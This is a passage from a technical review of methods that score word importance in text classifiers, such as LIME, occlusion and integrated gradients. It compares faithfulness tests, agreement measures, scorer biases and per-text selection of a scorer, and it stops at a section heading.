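Their measure of faithfulness adds together soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency (explained later in this section). They report the logarithm of the ratio of each scorer's result to the result for random scores, so zero means no better than random. The last column of the table comes from a separate test called answerability, in which a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, tries to predict the completion from only the highest-scoring half of a prompt's words.

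| Scorer | Known | LongRA | WikiBio | Correct guesses, Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 20% |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 | 39% |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 51% |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 | 45% |

On WikiBio, occlusion came first among the four older scorers on all six models. On Known, gradient-times-input has the best average, but it came first on only one of the six models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. LIME came first on the smallest Qwen2 model, integrated gradients on the larger Qwen2 and on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and occlusion on the smaller Gemma 2 and on Llama 3 with 8 billion.

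The averages in the LongRA column probably include numbers copied by mistake. Eight of the nine older scorers in the study have identical results, to four decimal places, on the two Gemma models, even though one model is more than four times the size of the other. Occlusion would still lead without the larger Gemma model.

Noiser came first on every model and task in the soft test. Part of its lead may come from the fact that Noiser and the test both disturb the numbers inside a token's embedding. On the answerability test, occlusion had more correct guesses than Noiser.

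On Known, LIME has the lowest average of the four under the soft test but the second-highest rate of correct guesses, with the same prompts and models. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues treat answerability as a measure of plausibility. On that reading the two results are compatible, because the large model can guess "basketball" from "LeBron" and "sport" whatever the smaller model relied on. Attention weights from the last layer led to as many correct guesses as gradient-times-input (31%), although they did slightly worse than random scores on the soft test.

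### The verdicts of 2019 and 2020

The earlier benchmarks also gave conflicting results. DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the seven datasets in ERASER. On e-SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437, compared with 0.180 for plain gradients and 0.105 for attention weights. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the corresponding scores were 0.212, 0.059 and 0.037.

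The exception was a set of full-length clinical trial reports, averaging 4,761 tokens, on which plain gradients reached a comprehensiveness of 0.046 and LIME only 0.006. The classifier for these reports performed poorly (an F1 score of 0.429), so there may have been little reliable evidence for any scorer to find. LIME's good results were also against weak alternatives, since the comparison did not include occlusion, integrated gradients or gradient-times-input.

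By contrast, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues found in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) that gradient methods were more faithful on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The two benchmarks used different classifiers, texts, tests and sets of scorers, and any of these could explain the contradiction. Finding out whether the test matters requires a comparison that changes only the test.

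### Why deleting words can mislead

Deleting "acting" and "superb" from the review in the first section leaves the classifier with "The plot drags but the is", which is unlike anything it saw in training. The probability therefore falls both because the evidence is gone and because the remaining text is odd, and comprehensiveness doesn't separate the two effects. The problem is worse for sufficiency. For a text of 300 tokens, the shortest rationale that DeYoung and colleagues include in their average leaves the classifier only three tokens.

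This may favor some scorers over others. Suppose a classifier leans toward "negative" whenever a sentence has no verb. Occlusion will then give the verb of a positive review a high score, and a deletion test will confirm that score, because both measure how the classifier responds when the verb is missing. LIME could benefit in the same way. Gradient-times-input has no such advantage, because it never runs the classifier on text with words removed. This might explain part of LIME's success in ERASER, though nobody has shown that it does.

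Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, checked how well the deletion tests work. They measured each test's diagnosticity, the share of cases in which it rates a scorer's explanation of a text higher than an explanation made of random scores. They used four datasets, classifiers built on BERT, SciBERT and RoBERTa, and five scorers: gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, two based on attention, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

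The average share was 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, so in most cases the random explanation did as well or better. These figures make the tests look slightly worse than they are, because ties count as failures. Zhao and Aletras use the normalised tests of Carton and colleagues, which set every negative drop to zero and so can produce ties. With many ties, the share can fall well below 0.5 even if the random explanation wins no more often than the real one. Still, a test that so often fails to separate a real scorer from random numbers is a poor basis for ranking real scorers.

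One of their examples is an abstract on aliskiren, a drug for high blood pressure. The top fifth of the tokens according to DeepLIFT repeated the drug's name and several common words many times. Deleting them gave a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.813, compared with 0.853 for deleting a random fifth, which was more varied. Repeated words filled up the rationale, as "worth every penny" did on the toy review.

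### Masking part of each token

Zhao and Aletras propose to remove a share of every token instead of the whole of a few. Their soft tests work as follows:

1. Take the scorer's importance for each token as a number a between 0 and 1.
2. For soft sufficiency, keep each number in the token's embedding with probability a and set the rest to zero.
3. For soft comprehensiveness, keep each number with probability 1 − a instead.
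4. Run the classifier on the altered embeddings and record the fall in the predicted class's probability, normalised as in the ordinary tests.

A standard BERT embedding has 768 numbers. If "superb" has an importance of 0.9 and "acting" 0.3, soft sufficiency keeps about 691 numbers of "superb" and 230 of "acting", while soft comprehensiveness keeps about 77 and 538. The soft tests remove a token entirely only if its importance is exactly 0 or 1, and they don't require choosing a rationale length k. Two scorers that select the same top words but weight them differently get the same result on the ordinary tests but different results on the soft ones.

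Diagnosticity rose with the soft tests:

| Test | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.358 | 0.428 | 0.372 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.526 | 0.516 | 0.561 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.300 | 0.368 | 0.294 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.462 |

Every row uses the same classifiers and texts, which makes this a controlled comparison, unlike the benchmarks of 2019 and 2020. When the test changes from ordinary to soft comprehensiveness, integrated gradients falls from first of the five scorers to fourth, gradient-times-input rises from last to second, and DeepLIFT rises from fourth to first. Under sufficiency, integrated gradients stays ahead of gradient-times-input in both versions. The soft scores are close together, so the new order is also uncertain, but integrated gradients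 no longer has the clear lead it had under ordinary comprehensiveness.

The improvement is also uneven. On AG News, a set of short news articles, soft comprehensiveness reached 0.649, the best result in the study, but soft sufficiency reached only 0.294, compared with 0.385 for ordinary sufficiency. On the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, soft comprehensiveness scored 0.406, slightly worse than ordinary comprehensiveness at 0.434.

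A deeper problem with the soft formulas is that a scorer can get a perfect result on both tests without ranking any words. If it gives every token an importance of 1, soft sufficiency keeps the whole text, so the prediction loses nothing, and soft comprehensiveness blanks the whole text, so the prediction loses as much as it can. The ordinary tests prevent this by removing the same number of tokens for every scorer. Results on the soft tests therefore depend on how one converts a scorer's raw numbers to the range from 0 to 1, as well as on whether the scorer found the right words.

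One of the examples in Zhao and Aletras would fit this explanation. Integrated gradients gave nearly equal importance to all the words of a news story about the American softball team. It scored 0.186 on ordinary comprehensiveness, just below the 0.194 of a random explanation, but 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness, where the random explanation scored 0.003. Zhao and Aletras see this as a strength of the soft test, which takes account of all the words when a prediction depends on all of them. But high, nearly equal scores would produce the same result even if the prediction had depended on only two words. The same doubt applies to the rankings of Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, which come from a soft test.

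### Stitching texts together

Another way to avoid deletion is to build a text for which the right answer is known in advance. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) joins several texts of different classes into a "mosaic". For sentiment, a mosaic of four might contain two positive and two negative sentences in random order, with a separator token between them. The mosaics use only sentences that the classifier labels correctly on their own, so it presumably found evidence for the label in each one. When a scorer is used to explain the class "positive", words that count for that class should lie in the positive sentences, and words that count against it in the negative ones.

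The TextFocus score is the share of the attribution that falls where it should:

TextFocus = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

TP is the total of the positive scores in sentences of the target class, and TN is the total absolute value of the negative scores in the other sentences. FP and FN are the corresponding totals for misplaced scores, with FP covering positive scores in the other sentences and FN covering negative scores in sentences of the target class. Each sentence's total is divided by its length so that long sentences don't dominate.

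Take a mosaic of "The acting is superb" and "The plot drags", with "positive" as the target class and these invented scores:

| The | acting | is | superb | The | plot | drags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.45 |

TP is 0.80/4 = 0.20, FN is 0.10/4 = 0.025, TN is 0.45/3 = 0.15 and FP is 0.06/3 = 0.02. The TextFocus score is 0.35/0.395, or 0.89. Random scores would give about 0.5.

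Mariotti and colleagues tested six scorers on three classifiers based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The datasets were SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (longer film reviews) and Emotion (tweets in six categories). The IMDB mosaics contain two texts instead of four because DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens.

| Dataset | Mosaics | Integrated gradients | LIME | Gradient-times-input |
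|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,746 | 0.918 | 0.902 | about 0.5 |
| Emotion | 1,202 | 0.943 | 0.845 | about 0.5 |
| IMDB | 7,014 | 0.830 | 0.852 | about 0.5 |

Plain gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient SHAP were also close to 0.5. Mariotti and colleagues name integrated gradients the best method overall, given its faithfulness and the computation it needs. Its lead over LIME was large only on Emotion, and LIME was ahead on IMDB. They chose the baseline input for integrated gradients, a token that stands for unknown words, because it did best on TextFocus. This gave integrated gradients a small advantage, though it also did well with the other baselines they tried. The comparison did not include occlusion.

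Giving the SST-2 model random weights lowered the average score of integrated gradients from 0.91 to 0.51. This supports the test, because a scorer whose output depended only on the wording of the text would have kept its score.

Gradient-times-input did no better than chance on TextFocus, but it beat integrated gradients on all three task averages in Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' paper. The models and tasks were also different, so the test may not be the only reason for the conflicting results. The conflict could be partly due to how the tests treat signs. TextFocus penalises a scorer that finds the right word but gets its sign wrong. The soft tests need an importance between 0 and 1, so they have no direct way to represent a word that counts against the prediction. A scorer that found the influential words but got half the signs wrong could therefore look useless on TextFocus and still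 do fairly well on a soft test.

TextFocus checks only whether the scores fall in the right sentence, not whether they fall on the right words. A scorer that gave every word in the positive sentences +1 and every other word −1 would get a perfect 1.0, but a top-k rationale drawn from those scores would be arbitrary. Mariotti and colleagues also point out that a positive review can contain criticism, in which case TextFocus penalizes a faithful scorer for identifying it.

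Stitching is still partly open to the objection to deletion. Every sentence in a mosaic is intact, but a classifier trained on single reviews has not seen four sentences in a row with opposite opinions. Mariotti and colleagues looked for side effects by repeating a sentence several times in one mosaic and comparing the word rankings between the copies. The average similarity was about 0.9, where 1 means identical, so a word's position in the mosaic makes little difference. The check does not show that a word gets the same score in a mosaic as it would in the sentence on its own.

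### Using only changes the model was trained for

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues turned the objection into a condition for faithfulness. They call an explanation faithful for a given set of input changes if it satisfies both agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how each of those changes affects the output. Validity means that the model's training included such changes or explicitly prepared the model for them.

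By this standard, occlusion and SHAP usually fail on validity. They replace words with zeros, random tokens or masks that the model never learned to interpret, so the measured effect partly reflects how the model extrapolates. Gradients can fail on agreement, as with the saturated word "funny" in the toy review. They predict the effect of removing a word only if the model is close to linear between the input with the word and the input without it, which ordinary training does not ensure.

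Madsen and colleagues solve the problem by changing the model rather than the scorer. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore masked tokens. In each training example, every word has the same probability of being replaced by a mask token, and that probability varies between 0 and 1 across examples, so text with any share of its words masked is normal input for the model. They then use occlusion, scoring each token by how far the output's raw score falls when a mask token replaces it. The training makes this measurement valid, but occlusion can still give an important token a low score when other tokens carry the same information.

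None of the comparisons above shows that its models met the condition for the changes its test made, but some come closer than others. BERT's pre-training masks about 15% of the tokens, so a comprehensiveness test that masks a short rationale is fairly close to BERT's training, while a sufficiency test that hides 80% or 99% of the text is very far from it. DeBERTa-v3 was pre-trained to detect replaced words rather than fill in masks, so the classifier used by Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues had probably not been trained on the mask token they use for occlusion. The soft tests resemble dropout, a common training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero, but dropout usually removes a small share of the values and the soft tests can remove nearly all.

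Madsen and colleagues note that one can also add masking when fine-tuning an existing model. But the fine-tuned model is a different classifier and may rely on different words, which is a drawback for someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

The table lists the best of the four scorers in each comparison that had a winner. For Zhao and Aletras, the winner is the scorer that most often beat a random explanation.

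| Study | Model | Test | Best of the four | Missing from the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | BERT or word vectors, with an LSTM | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | LIME, on 6 of 7 datasets | The other three |
| Zhao and Aletras | BERT, SciBERT, RoBERTa | Comprehensiveness | Integrated gradients | LIME, occlusion |
| Zhao and Aletras | The same | Soft comprehensiveness | Gradient-times-input, narrowly | LIME, occlusion |
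| Mariotti and colleagues | DistilBERT, SST-2 and Emotion | TextFocus | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
| Mariotti and colleagues | DistilBERT, IMDB | TextFocus | LIME | Occlusion |
| Ghasemi Madani and colleagues | Six generative models, Known | Soft tests, added together | Gradient-times-input | None |
| Ghasemi Madani and colleagues | The same, LongRA and WikiBio | Soft tests, added together | Occlusion | None |

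## Which words each scorer tends to pick

The scorers disagreed on the toy review because its formula had redundant, saturated and interacting words. On real text, they may also disagree because a scorer can favour certain words or positions regardless of what the classifier relied on. Jonathan Kamp of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and several co-authors studied this in three papers between 2023 and 2025. They looked first at how the rationale length k affects agreement, then at the kinds of word each scorer favours, and finally at what the scorers pick when a text contains nothing to find. All three papers include LIME, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, but none includes occlusion.

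### Measures of agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often run into disagreement between methods. Almost all thought it pointless to compare raw scores, since each method has its own scale. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs, and Krishna and colleagues based their measures of disagreement on these comparisons.

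Suppose two scorers give these top three words for the film review, ordered by the size of the score:

- superb (+), drags (−), acting (+)
- superb (+), but (+), drags (+)

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | shared words / k | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | shared words in the same place / k | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | shared words with the same sign / k | 1/3 = 0.33 |
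| Jaccard index | shared words / words in either list | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Agreement@k | mean share of scorers that picked each listed word | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The last measure comes from *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023). For two scorers it equals (1 + J)/2, where J is the Jaccard index, so two lists with no words in common still score 0.5. The mean Jaccard index of 0.27 that Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues found on medical abstracts would be 0.64 on this scale.

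In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared scorers' whole rankings of words using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They ran the scorers on 500 test texts from each of five datasets, once with a BiLSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions) and once with DistilBERT. Average agreement between scorers, leaving out attention and pairs of nearly identical scorers, was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. For LIME and integrated gradients on IMDB film reviews, agreement was 0.65 on the BiLSTM and 0.105 on DistilBERT.

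The type of network may explain a contradiction between Krishna and colleagues and Kamp and colleagues. With an LSTM classifier on news articles, Krishna and colleagues found that gradient methods agreed better with each other than with LIME. On DistilBERT, Kamp and colleagues found the highest agreement between LIME and Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP, and the lowest in pairs that included gradient-times-input or integrated gradients. Neely and colleagues compared two gradient-based scorers, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, on both kinds of network. For sentences from film reviews, the tau between them was 0.87 on the BiLSTM and 0.05 on DistilBERT. The Krishna and Kamp papers also used different datasets, so the type of network is only a likely explanation.

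### Letting the scores set k

Any measure based on top-k lists depends on k. Two random choices of 4 tokens from a text of 24 share 0.67 tokens on average, or 17% of the list, while two random choices of 7 share about 2.04, or 29%. Longer lists therefore overlap more, even if the scores are random.

In their 2023 paper, Kamp and colleagues let each text's scores determine k. (Chrysostomou and Aletras instead choose the length by deleting words and rerunning the classifier.) They treat the scores as a profile running along the text and keep a token if it meets two conditions:

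1. Its score is higher than the scores of the tokens directly before and after it.
2. Its score is above the mean score of the text.

Here is the film review again, with a full stop added:

| The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

"Plot", "but", "acting" and "superb" each score higher than their neighbours. "Plot" is below the mean of 0.72/9 = 0.08, so the rationale is "but", "acting" and "superb", and k is 3. A fixed k of 4 would have added "is", which scores only 0.05.

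The first condition keeps one phrase from taking several places in the rationale, but it can also exclude good words. If "is" scored 0.40, it would still score lower than "superb", and "acting" would no longer be a peak because "is" would score higher. The rationale would then omit the words with the second- and third-highest scores in the text.

Kamp and colleagues tested the rule on e-SNLI with six scorers: LIME, Partition SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and the last two multiplied by the input. Sundararajan and colleagues included that multiplication in their formula for integrated gradients, so the multiplied version appears to be the standard method. The "Integrated Gradient" in the papers is then the average gradient alone, which this report calls unmultiplied integrated gradients.

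The rule slightly increased how much gradient-times-input and unmultiplied integrated gradients agreed with the other scorers. For gradient-times-input, agreement rose by 0.10 over a fixed k of 1, 0.02 over a k of 4 and 0.01 over a k of 5. For unmultiplied integrated gradients, the largest gain was 0.04, over a k of 2. Neither gained anything over a fixed k above 5. A k of 4 is the natural comparison because people marked four words per text on average, and both scorers gained almost nothing over that k.

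Even these gains may come from keeping more tokens. The rule kept an average of 7.3 tokens for unmultiplied integrated gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. A year later, the same three researchers checked for this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024). They shuffled each scorer's scores within each text, applied the rule again, and measured agreement between the original and shuffled rationales. A scorer's rationale should agree better with other scorers' rationales than with its own shuffled version.

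They also tried a stricter second condition, which compares each score with the mean of the positive scores only. In the film review that mean is 1.02/5 = 0.20, so "but" drops out and k falls to 2. The original threshold was low because the −0.30 score for "drags" pulled down the mean.

| Scorer | Mean k, first rule | Own shuffled scores | Other scorers | Mean k, stricter rule | Own shuffled scores | Other scorers |
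|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.3 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.78 | 3.6 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.81 |
| Gradient-times-input | 6.8 | 0.59 | 0.56–0.60 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, unmultiplied | 7.3 | 0.60 | 0.58–0.59 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.58–0.64 | 3.8 | 0.55 | 0.57–0.65 |

Under the first rule, unmultiplied integrated gradients agreed better with its own shuffled scores than with any other scorer. On this evidence, Kamp and colleagues call both it and gradient-times-input unreliable. They prefer the stricter rule, under which every scorer passes, though the weakest pairs only tie with the shuffled scores when rounded to two decimals. Gradient-times-input's highest agreement with another scorer is 0.58, a Jaccard index of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for its shuffled copy. Setting k from the profile is a reasonable way to choose a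 rationale length when nobody has marked the texts by hand, but most of the disagreement remains.

### Nouns, determiners and full stops

The 2024 paper also examined which words the scorers disagree about. With k fixed at 4, about 10% of the tokens chosen by gradient-times-input and both versions of integrated gradients were punctuation marks. These scorers also differed from the rest in how often they chose stop words (very common words such as "the") and the main parts of speech. LIME, Partition SHAP and plain gradients formed a second group, whose choices were closer to the human annotators'. Kamp and colleagues found no significant difference within either group. Between the groups, 25 of 36 comparisons were significant. Integrated gradients × input, which fell roughly between the two groups, accounted for 6 of the 11 comparisons that were not significant.

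Full stops are unlikely to be real evidence in e-SNLI, because each text is a pair of sentences that normally end with one, whatever the label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some scorers may find roughly the right place in a sentence but miss the exact word, and so give the full stop credit that belongs to a nearby word.

Noun phrases show such near misses more precisely. The researchers used a parser to divide the texts into short syntactic spans, such as "the ships" or "are standing". They then looked at determiner-noun phrases in which LIME, Partition SHAP, plain gradients and gradient-times-input had each picked at least one word. Plain gradients picked the noun in 1,951 of these phrases, and in 899 of them (46%) gradient-times-input picked the determiner. Both scorers rarely picked both words in a phrase. A token-by-token comparison would often count "the" and "ships" as a complete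 disagreement, although both scorers had picked a word from the same phrase.

When a span counts as chosen if a scorer picks any word in it, average agreement between scorers under the first dynamic rule rises from 0.61 to 0.69. Kamp and colleagues compared these figures with random choices, which gave 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans, and concluded that scorers agree better on spans. But the random choices assumed four tokens per text, and the dynamic rule keeps more. The shuffled scores, which account for this, average 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. Against this baseline, the scorers beat chance by about 0.03 in both cases. The determiners and nouns show that scorers sometimes disagree only about which word to pick within a phrase, but the overall averages don't show that this accounts for much of the disagreement.

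The e-SNLI results also could not show whether a scorer tends to pick the full stop because of the token itself or because of where it occurs. Telling these apart requires texts in which any word can appear in any position.

### Texts with nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (December 2025), Kamp, Bakker and Blok built datasets of random 20-token sequences with random labels, so a classifier could learn nothing useful from the tokens or their order. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third mixed various punctuation marks. Each had 8,000 training and 1,000 test texts.

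The researchers trained two classifiers on them, BERT (110 million parameters) and the newer ModernBERT (149 million), ten times each from different random seeds. BERT learns a separate embedding for each position in the text, while ModernBERT uses rotary embeddings, which represent how far apart two tokens are. All twenty trained classifiers performed at chance level, as they should have.

For every test text they recorded only the top-scored token of each of the six scorers. If neither the scorer nor the classifier had any preference, these choices would spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the different tokens. Three measures describe how far they depart from that:

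- Bias-agg is the distance between a scorer's choices, combined over all ten runs, and an even spread.
- Bias-cons is the average distance between the choices from one run and those from another, so a low value means a stable pattern.
- Bias-attr is the average distance between one scorer's choices and those of each of the other five.

All three use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For distributions P and Q with the midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, it is

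JS(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

A scorer that chose the full stop 70% of the time and the comma 30% would be at a distance of 0.17 from an even split.

On ModernBERT, with full stops and commas, plain gradients chose the first token of the text far more often than any other. Unmultiplied integrated gradients spread its choices more evenly over the positions but preferred full stops to commas. On BERT, position bias appeared mostly towards the end of the text. For every combination of classifier, scorer and dataset, a randomisation test ruled out sampling noise as the explanation for the differences between runs, so the random seed also affects which words a scorer picks.

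ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT but more lexical bias, meaning a preference for particular tokens. Averaged over the six scorers, ModernBERT's lexical Bias-agg was higher than BERT's on all three datasets (0.15 vs. 0.05, 0.06 vs. 0.04, and 0.29 vs. 0.19). Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but they compared only two classifiers, which also differ in size, training data and position embeddings, so the results don't establish that reducing one bias increases the other.

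Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect these biases. On the dataset of different punctuation marks, every scorer's result was between −0.07 and 0.01, and plain gradients, the most biased scorer, got 0.00 on both tests with both classifiers. The classifiers did not rely on any of the words, so deleting words had no effect for the tests to measure.

### Causal sentences in every order

Kamp, Bakker and Blok then trained the same two models on a task they could learn, deciding whether a text contains causal statements. They took sentences from documents on climate change, Russian politics and traffic congestion and grouped them in threes, either all causal ("The amount of energy radiated back into space depends on...") or all non-causal. Each group appeared in all six possible orders, which gave 5,400 training texts and 600 test texts. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98.

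If one of the three sentences contains the strongest evidence, it appears twice in each position over the six orders. A scorer that follows the evidence should therefore choose each position equally often.

With BERT, the scorers slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts, which have no causal verb. With ModernBERT, bias was very low on the non-causal texts (0.01 to 0.03), and on the causal texts it ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. LIME was also the most stable across training runs. The runs differed most for the two versions of integrated gradients on BERT, where Bias-cons was 0.13 and 0.15.

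LIME on BERT mostly chose causal verbs such as "produce", "increases" and "depends". Unmultiplied integrated gradients on ModernBERT chose some causal verbs, but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate". The experiment did not measure lexical bias on these texts because real words have no even spread to compare with, so the evidence for the trade-off comes only from the artificial data.

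### The scorer or the classifier

Kamp and colleagues conclude that the bias probably comes from the scorers, because they had controlled for word and position in the data. But a classifier trained on balanced data can still be biased. BERT may have relied more on the last sentence even though that sentence was no more informative in the training texts, in which case a scorer that favoured it would be faithful.

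In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) attribute a similar pattern to the models. They studied four next-word prediction models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, and moved a ten-word window along each text so that the same words passed through every position. They scored each position with layer conductance, a relative of integrated gradients that measures how much the position contributes through a given layer. The average importance of each position was almost identical across eight different texts and one with its words scrambled (correlation above 0.99). In the early layers, the last two positions accounted for 30% to 40% of the importance, and in the final layer the last word accounted for nearly all of it.

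The result for the final layer certainly reflects the models, which compute the next word from the state at the last position. The evidence for the earlier layers is weaker. Scrambling the words shows that the pattern does not depend on the text, but a bias in layer conductance would also survive scrambling. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that other scorers might give different results. Kamp and colleagues' scorers did give different patterns on the same classifier, and the classifier alone cannot explain those differences. The bias most likely comes from both the classifier and the scorer, as their title says.

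### Shared preferences in a pool

Averaging and voting are based on the assumption that what most scorers agree on is more likely to be right. In 2024 Kamp and colleagues cautiously defended a version of this idea. They argued that a finding is more credible when different methods lead to it, so a scorer that disagrees with the majority is more likely to be unfaithful. They added that some scorers are similar by design, which weakens the argument. Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test of quality unless the true ranking is known. They argue that several different rankings can be equally faithful and that a correlation shows only that two rankings are alike.

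In several combinations of classifier and data in the 2025 experiments, the scorer that differed most from the others (the highest Bias-attr) was also the furthest from an even spread (the highest Bias-agg). This seems to support trusting the majority of scorers over the outlier, but it partly follows from how the measures work. The outlier is the biased scorer only when most of the others are close to neutral. If five scorers choose full stops and commas equally often and a sixth chooses full stops 70% of the time, the sixth is both the outlier and the most biased. If five choose full stops 70% of the time and the sixth chooses both equally often, the sixth is still the outlier, with a Bias-attr of 0.17 against 0.03 for the others, but it is the only one without a bias.

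Averaging the scorers therefore cannot remove a bias they all share. If every scorer adds 0.2 to the score of a full stop, so does their average. If only gradient-times-input and integrated gradients do so, the average of all four still adds 0.1. A vote can do worse, because if those two rank the full stop first while LIME picks "superb" and occlusion picks "acting", the full stop wins with two votes against one for each word. This is inferred from arithmetic, since none of the three papers by Kamp and his co-authors pooled the scorers. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proves that the average has a lower error than a typical member, but that lower error can still include all of a shared bias.

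The full stops in e-SNLI are the clearest warning for the pool of four, because gradient-times-input and both versions of integrated gradients chose them unusually often. The scorers' shared preference for the last sentence with BERT is harder to interpret, because their agreement doesn't show whether it came from the scorers or from BERT relying more on that sentence. Averaging the scorers would preserve the preference, which would be a mistake only if it came from the scorers.

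## Choosing a scorer for each text

Averaging and voting fail when most scorers in the pool share a bias. Choosing one scorer for each text can still work if at least one scorer finds good words and the selection rule identifies them. Chrysostomou and Aletras use a deletion test for this, and whether their results count as evidence depends largely on that test.

### The procedure

For a given text, classifier and rationale length K, the method has four steps:

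1. Run every scorer in the pool on the text.
2. Build one rationale per scorer, either top-k or contiguous.
3. Replace each rationale in turn with mask tokens, run the classifier, and measure how far its output moves from the output on the full text.
4. Keep the rationale that caused the largest change.

The six scorers in the pool are gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, LIME, DeepLIFT, attention weights, and scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Occlusion is not in the pool. Once the scores are available, choosing a scorer takes only six more forward runs per text, far fewer than LIME needs to produce its scores.

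Chrysostomou and Aletras tried four ways to measure the change in step 3 and report results for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance defined in the previous section. This divergence compares the probabilities of all the classes, so it also rises when masking makes the classifier more confident. In the film review, the probability of "positive" is 0.90. Masking "superb" might lower it to 0.45, a divergence of 0.18, while masking "but" might lower it to 0.87, a divergence of 0.002. Masking "drags" might raise it to 0.97, a divergence of 0.015. Between "but" and "drags", the method would therefore select "drags", even though that word counts against the prediction.

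They tested the method on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Words per text | Classifier | Rationale length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 18 | BERT | 20% |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage correct? | 305 | RoBERTa | 20% |
| AG News | Which of four topics is a news item about? | 36 | BERT | 20% |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not affect an outcome, according to the abstract of a clinical trial? | 363 | SciBERT | 10% |

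A rationale is therefore about 4 words long on SST, 7 on AG News, 36 on Evidence Inference and 61 on MultiRC.

### Results against the best fixed scorer

The baseline is the best single scorer, used for every text in the dataset. The tests are normalised comprehensiveness and normalised sufficiency, and higher is better for both. The last two rows come from Chrysostomou's doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, which describes the same experiments more fully. They show the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, after masking the rationale. This score is measured against the classifier's own predictions on the full texts, so a lower score means that masking changed more predictions.

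| Top-k rationales | SST | MultiRC | AG News | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, best fixed scorer | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness, selection | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Sufficiency, best fixed scorer | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Sufficiency, selection | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| F1 after masking, best fixed scorer | 63.3 | 67.3 | 78.8 | 32.6 |
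| F1 after masking, selection | 56.4 | 52.4 | 68.8 | 26.1 |

Comprehensiveness rose on all four datasets, by 40% or more on MultiRC and AG News and by about 5% on the other two. Sufficiency fell on three of the four. The pattern was similar with contiguous rationales, although comprehensiveness on SST stayed at 0.46.

The best fixed scorer is a demanding standard, because a user would not know in advance which scorer that was. For example, LIME's rationales were more comprehensive than scaled attention's on MultiRC but less comprehensive on SST. Choosing a scorer for each text gave significantly more sufficient rationales than a fixed scorer in 18 of 24 comparisons, covering six scorers on four datasets. It would therefore usually have improved both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for someone who would otherwise have picked a scorer blindly.

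### Strong and weak members of the pool

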